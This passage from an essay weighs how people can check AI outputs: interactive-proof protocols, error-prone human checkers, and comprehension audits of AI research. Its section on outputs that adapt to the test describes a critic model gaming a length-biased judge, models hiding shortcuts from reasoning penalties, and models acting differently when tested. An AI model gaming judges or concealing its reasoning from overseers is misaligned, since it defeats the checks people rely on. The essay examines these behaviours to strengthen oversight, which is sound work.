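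Guan and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits. Their oracle was a small classifier that predicts a digit from six visible pixels and is right 59.4% of the time. Each computation ran the classifier on many random sets of six pixels from one image and reported whether most of the predictions matched a proposed digit. The number of predictions per computation ranged from 256 to 2²⁶, or about 67 million.

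The checker needed a median of about 76 oracle queries regardless of the computation's size, and 80 for the largest computations. ε was typically between 0.30 and 0.32. When ε is 0.31, taking 77 samples reduces the chance of missing a false result to about one in two trillion. At the largest size, checking took an eighth as long as doing the calculation directly, but producing the proof took nearly 60 times as long.

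This was an easy test, as Guan and colleagues acknowledge. They chose images for which the computation was robust, and anyone can estimate a majority without a prover by sampling about 76 guesses. The protocol is necessary only when a computation does something more complicated with the answers than take a majority, or uses earlier answers to choose later questions.

The tasks where people most need help may also lack robustness. Chen and colleagues introduce their work with the example of checking a long legal contract, in which every passage must be correct. If one passage in 1,000 is bad, changing the answer about that passage makes the contract pass, so the checker must still read most of the contract. A program with one security hole or a proof with one false step presents the same problem.

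One suggestion is that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by putting each question to several people and taking the majority answer. That protects against a careless reader, but it doesn't help a checker who samples the answers. With 11 readers for each of 1,000 passages, a dishonest model can flip the majority on one passage by changing only six of the 11,000 answers, and a checker would need to sample about 1,800 answers to expect to find one of those six.

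The protocols also assume that someone can describe the computation, including which questions to ask and how to combine the answers. Nobody can yet describe how to choose a promising research project in that detail. Chen and colleagues' list of open problems includes tasks that people don't know how to do themselves.

### When the person checking makes mistakes

Both protocols treat the expert's answers as correct by definition and have a program do the checking. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, consider a person who questions a language model directly and sometimes makes mistakes. The person rejects the model's claim at the first failed check and accepts it after enough checks pass.

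Suppose a properly done check lets a false claim through with probability at most q, and the person does each check properly with probability at least c. In the worst case, a botched check always passes, so a false claim passes one check with probability at most

1 − c(1 − q)

A true claim passes a check if the model gives a usable reply, which happens with probability at least a, and the check is done properly, which happens with probability at least c. It passes n checks with probability at least (ac)ⁿ. This bound shrinks as n grows because each extra check, while protecting against false claims, gives a true claim another chance to fail.

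Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with Freivalds' test of a matrix product, for which q is 1/2. They aim to accept at most 5% of false products and at least 90% of true ones. They assume that a is 0.99, and their results imply that c is about 0.991. The table extends their five-check example to other numbers of checks at the same reliability.

| Checks | False product accepted, at most | True product accepted, at least |
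|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.5% | 92.8% |
| 5 | 3.3% | 91.1% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 89.4% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 68.9% |

Only five checks meet both targets. The actual drop would be steeper, because a person with a fixed amount of time does each check less carefully as the number of checks grows.

Multiplying the matrices in full would expose any false product if done correctly, but in the example the person gets this longer calculation right only 93.8% of the time. A false product could therefore pass up to 6.2% of the time, which misses the 5% target. The comparison depends entirely on the assumed difficulty. If full multiplication were half as demanding as Zhang and colleagues assume, it would meet both targets too.

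Checks that cover only a small part of a claim are much weaker. Suppose an organiser checks a conference schedule against 100 requirements, testing one at random each time, and does 90% of the checks properly. If only one requirement fails, the organiser needs more than 300 passed checks to accept the schedule with 95% confidence. The chance of doing that many checks without a mistake is practically zero, so the guarantee for correct schedules becomes worthless.

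No people took part in the study, so nobody knows what values of c are realistic. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which one model questioned another, but without fixed checks. On one set of difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 15% of a stronger model's wrong first answers unchanged and 67% of its right ones. On harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 32% of the wrong answers and only 25% of the right ones, so its approval was no longer a reason to believe an answer.

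### Outputs that adapt to the test

A rounding error doesn't depend on whether anyone is checking for it. The faulty Pentium gave the same wrong quotient in a laboratory and in a computer shop. Training, by contrast, changes a model in whatever direction improves its score, so a systematic weakness in the checker affects what the model learns. This seems to me the most serious reason to doubt that experience with numerical computing carries over to AI.

 

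Numerical computing has met a mild version of this problem before, when compiler writers deliberately tuned their products to the matrix300 benchmark. In training, a model can learn to exploit its judge without anyone intending it. The critic in the experiments by Kenton and colleagues did this as well. Before the researchers limited the length of its critiques, it wrote longer and longer ones and won almost every time, because the judge favoured longer text. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this, but they also kept the critic from explaining complicated objections properly.

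A penalty can also hide a problem instead of fixing it. If a developer penalises a model whenever its written reasoning mentions a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them. The developer could not tell from the written reasoning alone which had happened.

Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. The 3/N rule requires tests to resemble real use, so even a million tests without a failure would then bound the failure rate only in tests.

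Cryptographers have a good reply to this objection, because they designed soundness to hold against an opponent who adapts. For example, Freivalds' guarantee for checking matrix multiplication holds even if the producer of the answer knows about the test, as long as the random vector stays secret. Training a model against the test can therefore teach it little except to multiply matrices correctly.

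This protection covers only the formal claim, so a model can still satisfy a badly written specification in a way nobody wanted. It also assumes that the checking program works, but in July 2026 Lean's kernel accepted an invalid disproof of the Collatz conjecture.

Some protocols are sound only against provers that cannot break a cryptographic assumption, and AI may weaken such assumptions. Guan and colleagues cite AI results from October 2026, still under review, that would refute the exponential time hypothesis, a standard assumption about how hard some problems are. They also cite a faster attack on elliptic-curve cryptography that depends on those results being right. Their own protocol uses no cryptography, partly for this reason.

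Human checkers are harder to protect. Zhang and colleagues prove a guarantee that holds against any model, but only if the person's reliability stays above c however the model presents its evidence. A model could give accurate replies in a form that makes the person more likely to make mistakes. Zhang and colleagues point out that an average success rate measured on ordinary replies would not rule this out. For advice or research judgment, there is usually no check with a known q.

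### Whether somebody has to understand the result

The philosopher Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not know every part of it that matters for justifying its result. If human limits make that knowledge impossible, the process is essentially opaque. He argued in 2009 that computer simulation had made this a new problem for the philosophy of science, because no person can follow all the steps. By his definition, even ENIAC's firing tables were opaque to the people who used them, and so were the computer calculations that Hales's twelve referees could not certify.

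People disagree about how much this matters. Zhang and colleagues argue for "verifiability without transparency", meaning that a user can justifiably accept a claim by checking its consequences or supporting steps, without knowing how the model reached it. They add that a model's explanation may not describe how it produced the answer, and so can create a false sense of understanding. Their case is strong when there is a specification to check the answer against. For example, anyone can check Cole's factorization by multiplying his two factors, without knowing how he found them.

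The argument is weaker for the bottom row of the table. If no check can determine whether a research plan is sensible, the main safeguard is a person who understands the plan well enough to notice its flaws. Somebody also has to understand the specification, or a proof may establish the wrong theorem.

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) want AI companies to test directly whether people understand the AI work they approve. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output may overwhelm human oversight long before any single piece is too hard for an expert to understand, and that approval is meaningless when the people giving it don't understand the work.

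In a comprehension audit, independent experts with access to a company's internal work choose one contribution, such as an experiment or a change to a training method. They study it and call in the people responsible at short notice, so that they have little time to cram. The meeting resembles a doctoral oral exam and might last up to 90 minutes. The contributors may use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions.

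At least one person must be able to answer adequately for each important aspect. The contributors must thoroughly understand the design, how the code behaves and why they made their decisions, and have a good working knowledge of the results. They do not have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry can fully do that.

If the group fails, the company must pause the contribution and any release that depends on it until the contributors fill the gap. Repeated failures would suspend the responsible unit's authority to release anything. Individuals would face no penalty, because people who fear for their jobs have more reason to hide what they don't know.

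If a quarter of all contributions would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, the same chance requires 90 audits. A small programme can therefore detect a general loss of understanding but would probably miss one badly understood component, unless the auditors had a reason to look there.

Bodkin and colleagues also looked for signs of declining attention in public AI software projects. Between early 2024 and June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier level for changes with traces of AI use, and to 46% for other changes. These figures may overstate the decline in attention, because the typical regular contributor was submitting nearly three times as much code by the end of that period. Reviewers may have been writing about as many comments as before, though each line still got less discussion.

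No company has yet tried the audits. Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot without binding consequences. The auditors might depend on the company for income or access, and competition would give companies a reason to weaken the standard. Some researchers instead want to automate AI research without human inspection, although they acknowledge that nobody has solved the safety problems.

An audit could also pass people who are wrong. The Pentium's designers could probably have fluently explained their division table, including the mistaken boundary. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, programmers who had never spoken to each other made the same geometry errors, and an examiner with the same misconception would have accepted their explanations.
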